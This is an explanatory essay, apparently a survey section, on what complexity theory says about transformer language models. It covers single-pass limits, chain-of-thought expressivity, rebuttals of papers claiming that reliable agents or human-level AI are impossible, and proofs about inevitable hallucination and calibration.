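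For a layer of GPT-3's size, Hdp is 96 × 128 × 16 = 196,608. With one layer, the formula applies only to prompts of about 5 × 10^84 tokens or more, which exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. With two layers, the minimum length is about 10^1355 tokens, and with all 96, it is a number with about 2 × 10^116 digits.

Real transformers probably fail much sooner than these formulas guarantee. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs often greatly overestimate what a network can do. In the proof about John, Grace can compress her list by any mathematical method, whereas an attention layer can pass on only weighted sums. The theorems show that depth matters, but they give no useful estimate of how much depth a practical task requires.

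### What written steps add

When a model writes out its steps, each forward pass can use the result of the one before. In the cup problem, the model can write down the new order after each swap. In the chain of lookups, it can write each answer before looking up the next, and Chen and colleagues show that a single layer is then enough.

How much written-out steps add depends on how many tokens the model may write. The table combines results from Chiang, from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, and from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). "Averaging" means averaging hard attention, an idealised version in which each head divides all its weight equally among the positions with the highest score.

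| Written steps | What the model can compute | Attention | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Softmax | Up to a power of n |
| About log n | Only problems in TC0 | Softmax | About log n |
| About n | All problems that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, but nothing that needs much more than n² time | Averaging | About log n |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Averaging | About log n |
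| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can | Softmax | About log n |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved only that logarithmically many steps keep a transformer within L, and they knew of no problem where so few steps would help. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a tighter result, by Li and colleagues, which puts such models in TC0. For example, if a model has only two possible tokens and may write about ten steps for a 1,000-token input, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can check them all at once and keep the one in which the model would have written every token. With 1,000 steps there would be 2^1000 chains, too many for this method to work.

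Here too, the theory concerns growth rather than real sizes. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible chains of ten steps, too many for any circuit to check, so ten written steps may help a real model a great deal.

### How a transformer imitates a computer

At each step, a Turing machine reads the cell of tape under its head, writes a symbol there and moves the head left or right. A transformer has no tape. Instead, it writes one token for each step of the machine, recording what the machine wrote and how the head moved:

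| Step | Cell | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | right |
| 2 | 1 | B | right |
| 3 | 2 | C | left |

To carry out step 4, the transformer needs the symbol under the head. It adds up the moves (1 + 1 − 1 = 1) to get the head's position, cell 1. It then searches for the most recent step at cell 1, which is step 2, when the machine wrote a B there.

Attention computes averages rather than sums, which complicates the search. Steps 2 and 4 are both at cell 1, but the network has the position divided by the number of moves, which is 1/1 at step 2 and 1/3 at step 4. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by storing each average together with 1 divided by the number of moves. Step 2 becomes the pair (1, 1) and step 4 becomes (1/3, 1/3). These pairs point in the same direction, so they become identical when the network scales them to the same length. Step 3, at cell 2 after two moves,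 becomes (1, 1/2), which points in a different direction.

This construction has the model write one token for each step of the machine, so polynomially many tokens are enough to solve any problem in P. It assumes averaging attention, a rule that a position can't attend to itself, and a slightly generalised form of the normalisation that rescales numbers between layers. The upper limits on what the model can compute hold with or without these assumptions. The survey credits Jiang and colleagues with a 2026 proof that ordinary softmax transformers can also simulate any Turing machine when the number of steps has no limit. Even then, they can't solve problems that no computer can solve, such as the halting problem.

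### How many steps does it take?

A polynomial number of steps can still be far too many. For a 1,000-token problem, an algorithm that takes n² steps requires a million written tokens, and one that takes n³ steps requires a billion. Merrill and Sabharwal think running a large transformer for polynomially many passes is probably impractical.

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proved that many short chains, written at the same time and combined by a vote, can't replace one long chain on a version of the route problem, although they would be much faster. The model is given a network made of two separate parts and must identify which of two destinations is in the same part as the starting point. A chain of polynomial length can always find the answer. If TC0 doesn't contain L, polynomially many chains of constant length do hardly better than a coin flip, because taking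 the vote is itself a calculation in TC0.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also studied a simplified model in which each written step is a query that reveals the neighbours of one point. If the network consists of two paths with ten links each, and the starting point and both destinations are endpoints, nine queries always settle which destination is on the same path as the starting point. With four or fewer, the chance of a correct answer is exactly one half, so a majority vote among a thousand independent four-query attempts is no better than guessing.

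They then tested small transformers trained on such networks, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. Within a certain range of lengths, slightly shorter chains needed far more votes to reach the same accuracy. When they trained a model on the task with reinforcement learning, its chains gradually grew longer, as DeepSeek-R1's had during its own training. The proofs don't guarantee that a model will learn to use extra steps, but this experiment is evidence that training can teach it to do so.

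Peng and colleagues proved that a single layer needs at least on the order of √(n/(Hdp)) written steps to follow a long enough chain of lookups. With GPT-3's dimensions, n/(Hdp) reaches 1 only at about 200,000 items, so experiments like those of Mirtaheri and colleagues are a better practical guide.

### What training finds

All the positive results are about what some set of weights could do, and training may not find those weights. Parity is in TC0, for example, but Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on it without written steps, and they failed to learn it.

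To solve 10110 in written steps, the model writes the running parity 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last token is the answer. Each new token depends only on the previous one and the next bit of the input. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite a theory, known as the globality barrier, which suggests that transformers learn efficiently only when each written step depends on a small number of earlier tokens. A running parity meets that condition, but an immediate answer doesn't, because it depends on every bit of the input. The written steps therefore help with learning, even though a transformer can represent parity without them.

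The same is probably true of many tasks at the sizes people care about. If 96 layers are enough in principle and the model still fails, the theorems about single passes can't explain the failure. Better training, or training on worked steps, might fix it.

### *Faith and Fate* and the models since

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri, Ximing Lu and colleagues tested language models on multiplication, on logic puzzles such as Einstein's riddle, and on choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right. Performance fell quickly as the problems required longer chains of operations. GPT-3 models that the researchers trained extensively on such tasks did well on problem sizes from their training data but failed on larger ones.

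Peng and colleagues thought their complexity results largely explained these failures, but the results don't explain the errors in multiplication. All three tasks resemble evaluating a circuit or checking a set of logical conditions, and a single pass can't do either in general if the usual conjectures are true. But a general circuit can be much harder to evaluate than the one that multiplies two numbers. Chiang lists multiplication among the operations in TC0, which means that a fixed number of stages is enough to multiply numbers of any length. GPT-4's errors must therefore have had another cause. The trained models' failure on larger problems suggests that they hadn't learned a general procedure.

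Reasoning models soon did much better. In September 2024 the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported that OpenAI's o1 could multiply numbers of up to nine digits with decent accuracy, while GPT-4o struggled beyond four. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 puzzles in the style of Einstein's riddle. GPT-4o solved 32% of them and o1 solved 81%, although accuracy still fell as the puzzles got larger, as it did in Apple's 2025 study of other puzzles. The improvement fits the theory, since OpenAI trained o1 to write long chains of thought. But o1 also differed from GPT-4o in other ways, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from those chains.

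By 2026, models were completing far longer arguments than any of these tests required. Aaronson reports that an internal OpenAI model solved about a tenth of roughly 4,000 longstanding open problems in mathematics and computer science, using about three hours of heavy computation on each. These results don't measure multiplication without a calculator, but each proof is a long chain of dependent steps, a kind of work that *Faith and Fate* found models did badly in 2023.

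## Does complexity theory rule out reliable AI agents or human-level AI?

Complexity theory doesn't rule out reliable AI agents or human-level AI, though two widely discussed papers argue that it does. The first, on AI agents, relies on a theorem showing that some tasks need a lot of computation, but the theorem doesn't establish this for the everyday tasks the paper names. The second, on human-level AI, proves that no efficient method can learn from every possible kind of data, which leaves open whether one can learn from human behaviour.

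### A limit on operations per prompt

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) start from the amount of computation a language model does on a prompt. They estimate it at about N²d operations, where N is the number of tokens and d is the number of entries in each token's representation. This total depends on the prompt's length, not on how hard the question is. When they ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, it performed 109,243,372,873 operations for any 17-token prompt, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed an algebra puzzle.

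According to their theorem, if a prompt of length N contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is less than N, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". They use "hallucinate" broadly enough to cover a correct answer that the model reached by luck. Their examples of such tasks include multiplying matrices, finding the shortest path between every two points in a network, and checking that a travelling salesperson's route is the shortest possible. They add that checking such work often takes at least as long as doing it, so one agent can't in general verify another's work.

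The paper attracted little notice until Wired covered it in January 2026. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, told Wired, "There is no way they can be reliable," and Futurism repeated the quote.

The starting point is sound, since a model that answers immediately with a fixed amount of computation must get some hard questions wrong. But the formula is a poor guide to that amount. For the 17-token prompt, N²d gives about 25 million operations over the model's 28 layers. Nearly all of the 109 billion operations come from multiplying each token's representation by the model's 3.2 billion weights, a step the formula leaves out.

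### Which tasks need n³ steps?

The proof cites the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. The theorem shows that computers can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. For example, some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n², where n is the length of the input.

The argument resembles Turing's proof about the halting problem. Suppose a program D receives the code of another program, runs that program on its own code for n² steps, and gives the opposite yes-or-no answer. Any program that always finishes within n² steps gives a different answer from D when run on its own code, so no such program can solve D's problem. D needs only slightly more than n² steps, and the extra steps are the overhead of running another program.

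The theorem therefore guarantees that hard problems exist, but it doesn't show that matrix multiplication is one of them. For that example, Sikka and Sikka cite the running time of the textbook method, which shows only that n³ steps are enough, not that they are necessary.

In fact they aren't necessary. The textbook method can treat each matrix as four blocks and multiply eight pairs of blocks. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven block multiplications and some extra additions. Applied repeatedly to blocks within blocks, his method multiplies two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices with 7^10 multiplications, or about 282 million, instead of 8^10, or about 1.07 billion. The number of steps grows as n^2.81, and later methods have reduced the exponent to less than 2.372.

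The shortest-path example lasted much longer. For decades the best methods beat n³ only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n, and researchers came to treat n³ as a working assumption. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gave an algorithm that takes about n^2.9995 steps when the path lengths are whole numbers of moderate size. An employee had asked an internal Anthropic model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, and the model discovered the core of the algorithm in a session of 16 million output tokens without human input. The two researchers simplified and strengthened the result, and the model then verified the main theorems with the proof assistant Lean.

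Earlier theorems had shown that programs that only add and compare path lengths need n³ steps. The new algorithm instead uses known techniques to translate the problem into a question about triangles in a network, and then into computing selected entries of the product of two long, thin matrices. It skips the operations that only the other entries need.

The practical saving is negligible. For a network of a million points, n^0.0005 is about 1.007, so the new method would save less than 1% even if it had no overhead. But the result shows how risky it is to infer a minimum running time just because nobody has found a faster method.

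### The prompt is longer than the matrix is wide

Even if both tasks did need n³ steps, that would be within the N²d operations the theorem allows. The n in the theorem is the number of rows in a matrix, while N is the length of the prompt. Two 100-by-100 matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so N is at least 20,000. If d is 3,072, as in the small Llama model, N²d is about 1.2 trillion operations, and the textbook method needs a million multiplications. In general, N is at least 2n², so the theorem allows at least 4n⁴d operations, which is more than n³ for matrices of any size.

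Sikka and Sikka say that a model can't multiply matrices whose dimensions exceed its vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000, two such matrices would require a prompt of five billion tokens. The long-context models Sikka and Sikka mention accept about a million.

The number of stages is a better measure of what a single pass can do than the number of operations, because a pass with enough operations for a task must still fit the calculation into a fixed number of stages. Matrix multiplication can fit in theory, since all its entries can be computed in parallel and it belongs to TC0.

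The operation count matters more when a short prompt describes an enormous task. Sikka and Sikka say that a program that uses no shortcuts, such as approximations, must compare a route through 20 cities with about 10^17 others to check that it is the shortest. But an exact method from 1962 avoids most of these comparisons. For each set of cities and each possible last city, it keeps only the shortest route that visits the whole set and ends there. For 20 cities it takes about 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

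Another of their tasks is to list every string of k tokens. This would take any computer exponentially long, because the list itself is that long. They also claim that a model can't even give the number of strings. With a vocabulary of two tokens and k = 10, the answer is 2^10 = 1,024, which takes a few multiplications to compute.

Some of their examples are provably hard, such as deciding whether a Petri net, a diagram used to model processes that run at the same time, can reach a given state. Researchers proved in 2021 that the worst-case time for this grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. That rules out a practical general solution by any software, not just language models.

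### Checking can be cheaper than solving

The claim about verification fails even for matrix multiplication. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check whether C is the product of A and B:

1. Choose a list r of n random 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two results differ, C is wrong.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but someone claims that the last entry is 51. With r = (0, 1), the second step gives (22, 50) and the third gives (22, 51), which exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), both steps give (19, 43), so the check misses the error.

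A wrong answer fails each round with a probability of at least one half. This is because each wrong entry of C is multiplied by a random digit, and changing that digit from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, whatever the other digits are. At most one of the digit's two values can therefore hide the error. After 20 independent rounds, the chance of missing an error is less than one in a million.

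For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, 20 rounds of checking take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute the product by the textbook method. Many other tasks are also easier to check than to solve. Finding a proof may take years, but a proof assistant can check each step mechanically. Sikka and Sikka are right that some tasks are as hard to check as to solve, but this isn't true of every task that takes n³ steps or more.

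### Written steps and tools

The N²d budget also covers only processing the prompt, and every token the model writes adds more computation. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that writes out enough steps can in principle solve any problem in P, which includes every task solvable in n³ steps.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, though they call this an intuition and leave the analysis for later work. One of their reasons is that each step can still do only the same limited amount of computation. But an algorithm can usually be divided into steps that need no more than that. Matrix multiplication, for instance, consists of ordinary multiplications and additions.

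Their other reason is that reasoning models can't write enough tokens, which is a real practical constraint. If each multiplication takes ten tokens, multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices takes about 10 million tokens, fewer than Anthropic's model wrote in the shortest-paths session. Two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices would take 10 billion. But a model that can run code doesn't need to write any of this out, and an ordinary computer multiplies the larger pair in a fraction of a second.

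The theorem nominally includes agents, but Sikka and Sikka concede that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and mention composite systems as a way to reduce the problem. Vishal Sikka told Wired, according to Futurism, that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". Most working agents use tools, so these concessions apply to them.

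The best defence of the theorem, from an opinion piece in the Financial Express, is that the model itself has to decide when to use a tool and what input to give it, so a model that doesn't notice a task is too hard may never use the calculator. This does happen, but the theorem doesn't show that it must. Recognising a large multiplication is far easier than doing it, and a developer can tell an agent to run code for all arithmetic. Experiments are needed to measure how often agents misjudge such cases. OpenAI's finding that agents failed more than half the time on its own researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks is better evidence of unreliability than the theorem.

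### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Sikka and Sikka also cite an experiment from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, four puzzles that become harder in controlled steps. The models had no tools and attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and a simulator checked every move. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

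Accuracy fell gradually, then dropped to nearly zero:

| Puzzle | Size at which accuracy collapsed | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | from 7 or 8 disks | 127 or 255 |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs of people | 11 |

The fourth puzzle, rearranging stacks of blocks, gave less consistent results. Near the collapse, the models also began writing shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help.

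*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, identified a clear mistake in the original River Crossing tests. They included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Lawsen also argued that the models were cutting long answers short. When asked for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

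Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the unsolvable cases and everything above 12 disks. The main finding survived because the collapse came at smaller sizes. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well below that number. Trying to save space doesn't explain the errors either, since with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

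The models of early 2025 did have trouble carrying out long procedures, but the theorem can't be the reason. The full solution to the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi takes about 2,550 tokens, and a model does billions of operations for each token, far more than it needs to choose the next move.

Small errors that accumulate are a more likely cause. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on a task where nearly all of them got the first step right, and found that accuracy still fell as the number of steps grew. Larger models completed many more steps. Accumulated error doesn't fully explain the results of Apple's experiment, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

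Later in 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* described a system that used language models to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. Voting can make such a system much more reliable than any one model in it. A model that errs once in 1,000 moves will almost certainly fail over a million. If five copies vote on each move and their errors are independent, the majority errs about once in 100 million moves, so the chance of any mistake in a million is about 1%. In practice, copies of a model often make the same mistake, which makes voting less effective.

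Worst-case complexity is also a poor predictor of which problems are hard for language models. *LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 12 standard problems without tools. The rank correlation between a problem's worst-case running time and the number of tokens the models wrote was between 0.01 and 0.21, where 1 would mean that both measures put the problems in the same order. For lists of 80 numbers, one model needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy at sorting than at subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers add up to a given total. Sorting is easy for ordinary programs, while no known method solves every case of subset sum efficiently. But sorting requires a long answer with no mistakes, and many subset-sum problems have shortcuts.

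### A proof about learning from human behaviour

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a more sweeping result. It concludes that no practical method can produce human-like AI by learning from data, and that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

An imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has perfect data and access to every present and future learning method. Each data point pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program of limited size that chooses suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance. If one in four possible behaviours is suitable, chance is 25%. The margin above chance may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some power of 1/n, where n is the length of a situation's description. The method needs only a small probability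 of finding such a program.

The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. That problem provides samples of inputs labelled 0 or 1 and guarantees that one of two things is true. Either a small, efficient program predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to work out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, so an efficient solution would also give efficient solutions to thousands of problems that most researchers believe have none. The argument then runs as follows:

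1. Suppose a fast learning method for human-like behaviour exists.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on new samples. Repeat the process many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats guessing, the labels are predictable. If it doesn't, they almost certainly aren't.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, so the learning method can't exist.

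Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies the error in the second step. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to data that can follow almost any pattern, on which it could fail. The proof works only for a method that can learn from any data a computer can efficiently generate, which is a far harder task than learning human behaviour.

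Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels of the photographs in ImageNet". Every step stays the same, but the conclusion is now that no practical method can learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks were already doing by 2012. The same argument would even make it infeasible to learn whether a picture is darker than a fixed level of grey.

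Van Rooij and colleagues regard their result as a lower limit on the real difficulty, because they gave Dr. Ingenia perfect data and a very low standard to meet. Those conditions make the task easier, but requiring the method to work on any data makes it harder, and the proof does not show that the first effect is larger than the second.

A better proof might use the fact that people can follow almost any procedure. For example, people can encrypt messages with pen and paper, and a good cipher is infeasible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy replies that the data might include the written steps, which would make learning easier. If someone deliberately removed those steps, the task would be hard but would no longer be a natural test of learning from people. The formal task also averages over situations, so a program could fail at every cipher and still beat chance overall.

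Language models already learn one kind of human behaviour, choosing the next word in a text. A random guess from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is right about once in 50,000 tries, and the models do far better. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, and van Rooij and colleagues allow that small cases may be solvable. But the theorem doesn't specify the size at which learning becomes infeasible, so it can't support a forecast for the next few decades.

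Assuming the usual conjectures, the proof does establish that no efficient method can learn every pattern that a small, fast program could produce. This undermines the argument that training must eventually produce human-level AI because the brain is a kind of computer. Whether training succeeds depends on how well the method suits the structure of human behaviour, which nobody has described mathematically. Guerzhoy agrees that human-level AI isn't provably inevitable, and he doesn't claim to have proved it possible.

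## Do the proofs that language models must hallucinate set a ceiling on quality?

The proofs do not set a ceiling on quality. The best-known one shows that every computer program must answer some conceivable questions wrongly, but those errors can be as rare as anyone likes. A statistical proof is more informative, because it gives a minimum error rate for models that have only learned to imitate text. A model can get below that rate by saying "I don't know", and how often it says so depends largely on how developers train and grade it.

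### A truth that contradicts every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination much more broadly than usual. It starts from a target function, which assigns exactly one correct answer to each of the infinitely many possible strings of text. A model hallucinates if it gets at least one string wrong at every stage of its training on examples of that function, even if its wrong answers are implausible.

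The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts from a table with a row for every model and a column for every question. The corner of such a table might look like this, with invented answers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **3** | 6 | 9 | 10 |
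| Model B | 4 | **5** | 9 | 10 |
| Model C | 4 | 6 | **8** | 10 |
| Model D | 4 | 6 | 9 | **9** |
| Target 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Target 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 11 |

Target 1 adds 1 to each answer on the diagonal, so model A is wrong on question 1, model B on question 2, and so on. Each model gets the other three questions right.

For each question, target 2 is one more than the largest answer in the column from the top row down to the diagonal. For question 3, models A, B and C answer 9, 9 and 8, so the target is 10. Model A is now wrong on every question, model B on every question from the second onwards, and model C on at least every question from the third onwards. If the table continues forever, every model makes infinitely many mistakes. The full table also has a separate row for each stage of each model's training, so longer training doesn't help.

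This argument doesn't depend on neural networks. The rows can include every program that runs in polynomial time, which covers existing language models. For programs in general, Xu and colleagues take each program separately and construct a target function that it gets wrong. Their result therefore applies to any program that always gives an answer, including the one in a pocket calculator and whatever replaces the transformer.

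The proof's weak point is its target function, which is defined only as contradicting the models and needn't have anything to do with geography, medicine or any other subject. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, so real models must hallucinate too. But the proof shows only that each model fails on some set of questions, not that anyone would ask them. Of the five questions to ask about an impossibility theorem, the proof is strong on which systems it covers but weak on the range of tasks and on what counts as failure.

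Xu and colleagues also describe two exceptions. The first is a model that never answers, and so never hallucinates. The second is a model that receives information about the target function from a source other than its training examples, such as a search engine or a database. They call their main theorem "inapplicable" in that case. They extend this second exception to code interpreters and calculators, which seems too broad, because a model combined with a fixed program is a larger program, and another target function can make it hallucinate. The exception makes more sense for a source that contains the right answers.

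A later synthesis, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, adds an argument based on the halting problem, which avoids the contrived target. Suppose a model answered "yes" or "no" to every question about whether a program halts, and was wrong in only finitely many cases. A programmer could add a table of corrections for those cases, and the corrected model would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So the model must be wrong infinitely often, unless it is allowed to answer "unknown", as practical halting checkers do.

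The synthesis also restates the diagonal argument, but incorrectly. To guarantee that every model makes infinitely many errors, it matches question number k with model number k mod (k + 1), the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the argument guarantees only one error per model. The version by Xu and colleagues doesn't have this gap, so the conclusion still holds.

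### Infinitely many errors can be very rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and strengthen it by showing that a single set of correct answers can cause every program to make infinitely many errors. They object to what people infer from the theorem, because making infinitely many errors doesn't determine how often a user meets one.

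Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users ask one of those only about once in a million times.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that, whatever the correct answers are and however the questions are distributed, some training method makes the probability of an error as small as desired, provided the training data is correct and there is enough of it. Their method just memorises questions and answers. This works because very long questions are rare enough to ignore, and a large enough collection will contain nearly all the short questions that people ask.

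They don't recommend this method, because the amount of data it might need grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible strings of 20 characters. They also show that no method can do much better in the worst case without assuming something about the structure of language. So the theorem doesn't provide a practical way to build reliable models, but it does show that diagonalisation can't be why a chatbot gets a common question wrong. The cause must be the data or the training method, and developers can improve both.

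### Facts that appear only once

The statistical proofs deal with errors that people encounter in practice. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them his real birthday, which is in autumn.

An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), explains why a base model would do this. A base model has been through pre-training only, so it has learned to imitate text but not to be a helpful assistant. Suppose its training text contains a billion statements of somebody's birthday, and 200 million of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. Alan Turing devised a statistical estimate that uses such single appearances to predict how often something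 new will turn up. Here 20% of the statements are single appearances, so about 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources would be about people whose birthdays are not in the training text.

If a base model imitates those sources well, about 20% of its birthday statements will also be about such people. No pattern connects a name with a date, so the model can only guess these birthdays, and it will be right once in 365 times. About 19.9% of all its birthday statements will therefore be false, even if every statement in its training text was true.

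This reasoning assumes the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Kalai and Vempala proved that the rate of false statements is at least the share of facts that appear only once, minus a measure of miscalibration and some terms that are usually small. They stress that this doesn't make hallucination inevitable.

### Why generating is harder than classifying

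Kalai and colleagues later derived the result from a more general one, which connects the errors a model makes when it writes with the errors it would make in a true-or-false quiz. Half the items in the quiz are statements from the training source, all of them valid. The other half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. The model takes the quiz by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above a certain threshold. The formula is

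err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | The share of the model's own output that is false |
| err_iiv | The share of quiz items it gets wrong ("iiv" is short for "Is it valid?") |
| \|V\| and \|E\| | The number of valid statements and the number of plausible falsehoods |
| 1/\|E\| | The threshold for accepting a statement |
| δ | The gap between how often the model and the training source produce statements above the threshold |

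The proof considers the two kinds of quiz mistake separately:

1. The model may accept a falsehood. Each falsehood comes up in the quiz with probability 1/(2|E|). If the model accepts it, the model also writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice as high. Falsehoods above the threshold therefore make up at least twice as large a share of the model's output as of the quiz.
2. The model may reject a valid statement. Suppose such statements make up 30% of the training source. They are then 15% of the quiz, since only half the quiz comes from that source. If δ is zero, the model itself also writes statements below the threshold 30% of the time.
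3. Few of those can be valid. There are only |V| valid statements, and below the threshold each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of the output. The rest of the 30% is false.
4. Adding the two parts gives the formula. If δ isn't zero, the 30% in step 2 can be smaller by up to δ.

For the birthday example, Kalai and colleagues use a version of the formula for questions and answers. Items about people the model has never seen make up 20% of the quiz. The model can only guess on these and gets half of them wrong, which adds 10 percentage points to err_iiv, and the formula doubles this to 20. Each question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the formula then subtracts 2/364, or about half a point. With a billion training statements, it subtracts another half a point for chance variation in the sample.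 The error rate is therefore at least about 19% minus δ, with 99% probability.

With only a million statements, the allowance for chance would be nearly 12 percentage points and the guaranteed minimum error rate would fall to about 8%. The true rate would probably still be close to 20%, because the proof allows generously for chance in small samples. The bound couldn't be raised much, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every date it has seen and guesses the rest, with an error rate only slightly above the guaranteed minimum.

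Pre-training tends to keep δ small. If the model gave statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up a little would reduce the loss. Training makes this kind of improvement, so a well-trained base model should have few left to make.

### Errors outside the birthday argument

The 20% applies to arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes about facts that appear many times in the training data, or about systematic ones such as 572 being less than 120,523. Books and articles usually appear in many places, so chatbots' invented references must have another cause, such as a model that is too small. Better designs may remove such errors.

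The more general formula does apply to them, because a model that is badly suited to a task will also do badly in the quiz. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so it can't be right more than 50% of the time. This proven limit disappeared when developers switched to models that read the whole sentence.

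Counting letters is a more recent case. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out in its chain of thought and counts reliably. Kalai and colleagues think spelling the word out helps because models read tokens rather than single letters.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, find that a model usually can't avoid the birthday errors by giving up calibration if it still says new things. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement from outside its training data, and prove that innovation leads to hallucination with high probability. More data alone doesn't prevent this. However, they assume that all statements outside the training data are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for mathematics, where a model can work out which new statements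 are true. The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 were new statements, and proof checkers have confirmed some of them.

### Saying "I don't know"

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" when it can't answer with either. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

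The formula allows for this through δ. Suppose a model gives the memorised date for the 80% of birthday questions it has seen and says "I don't know" to the other 20%. It puts all its probability on one answer to each question, so all its output is above the threshold. The training source always gives a date, and only 80% of its answers are above the threshold. That makes δ 20 points, which cancels the bound. By not guessing, the model imitates its training text less closely but is more reliable about birthdays.

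Developers make this trade after pre-training. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala link this loss of calibration to a fall in hallucinations.

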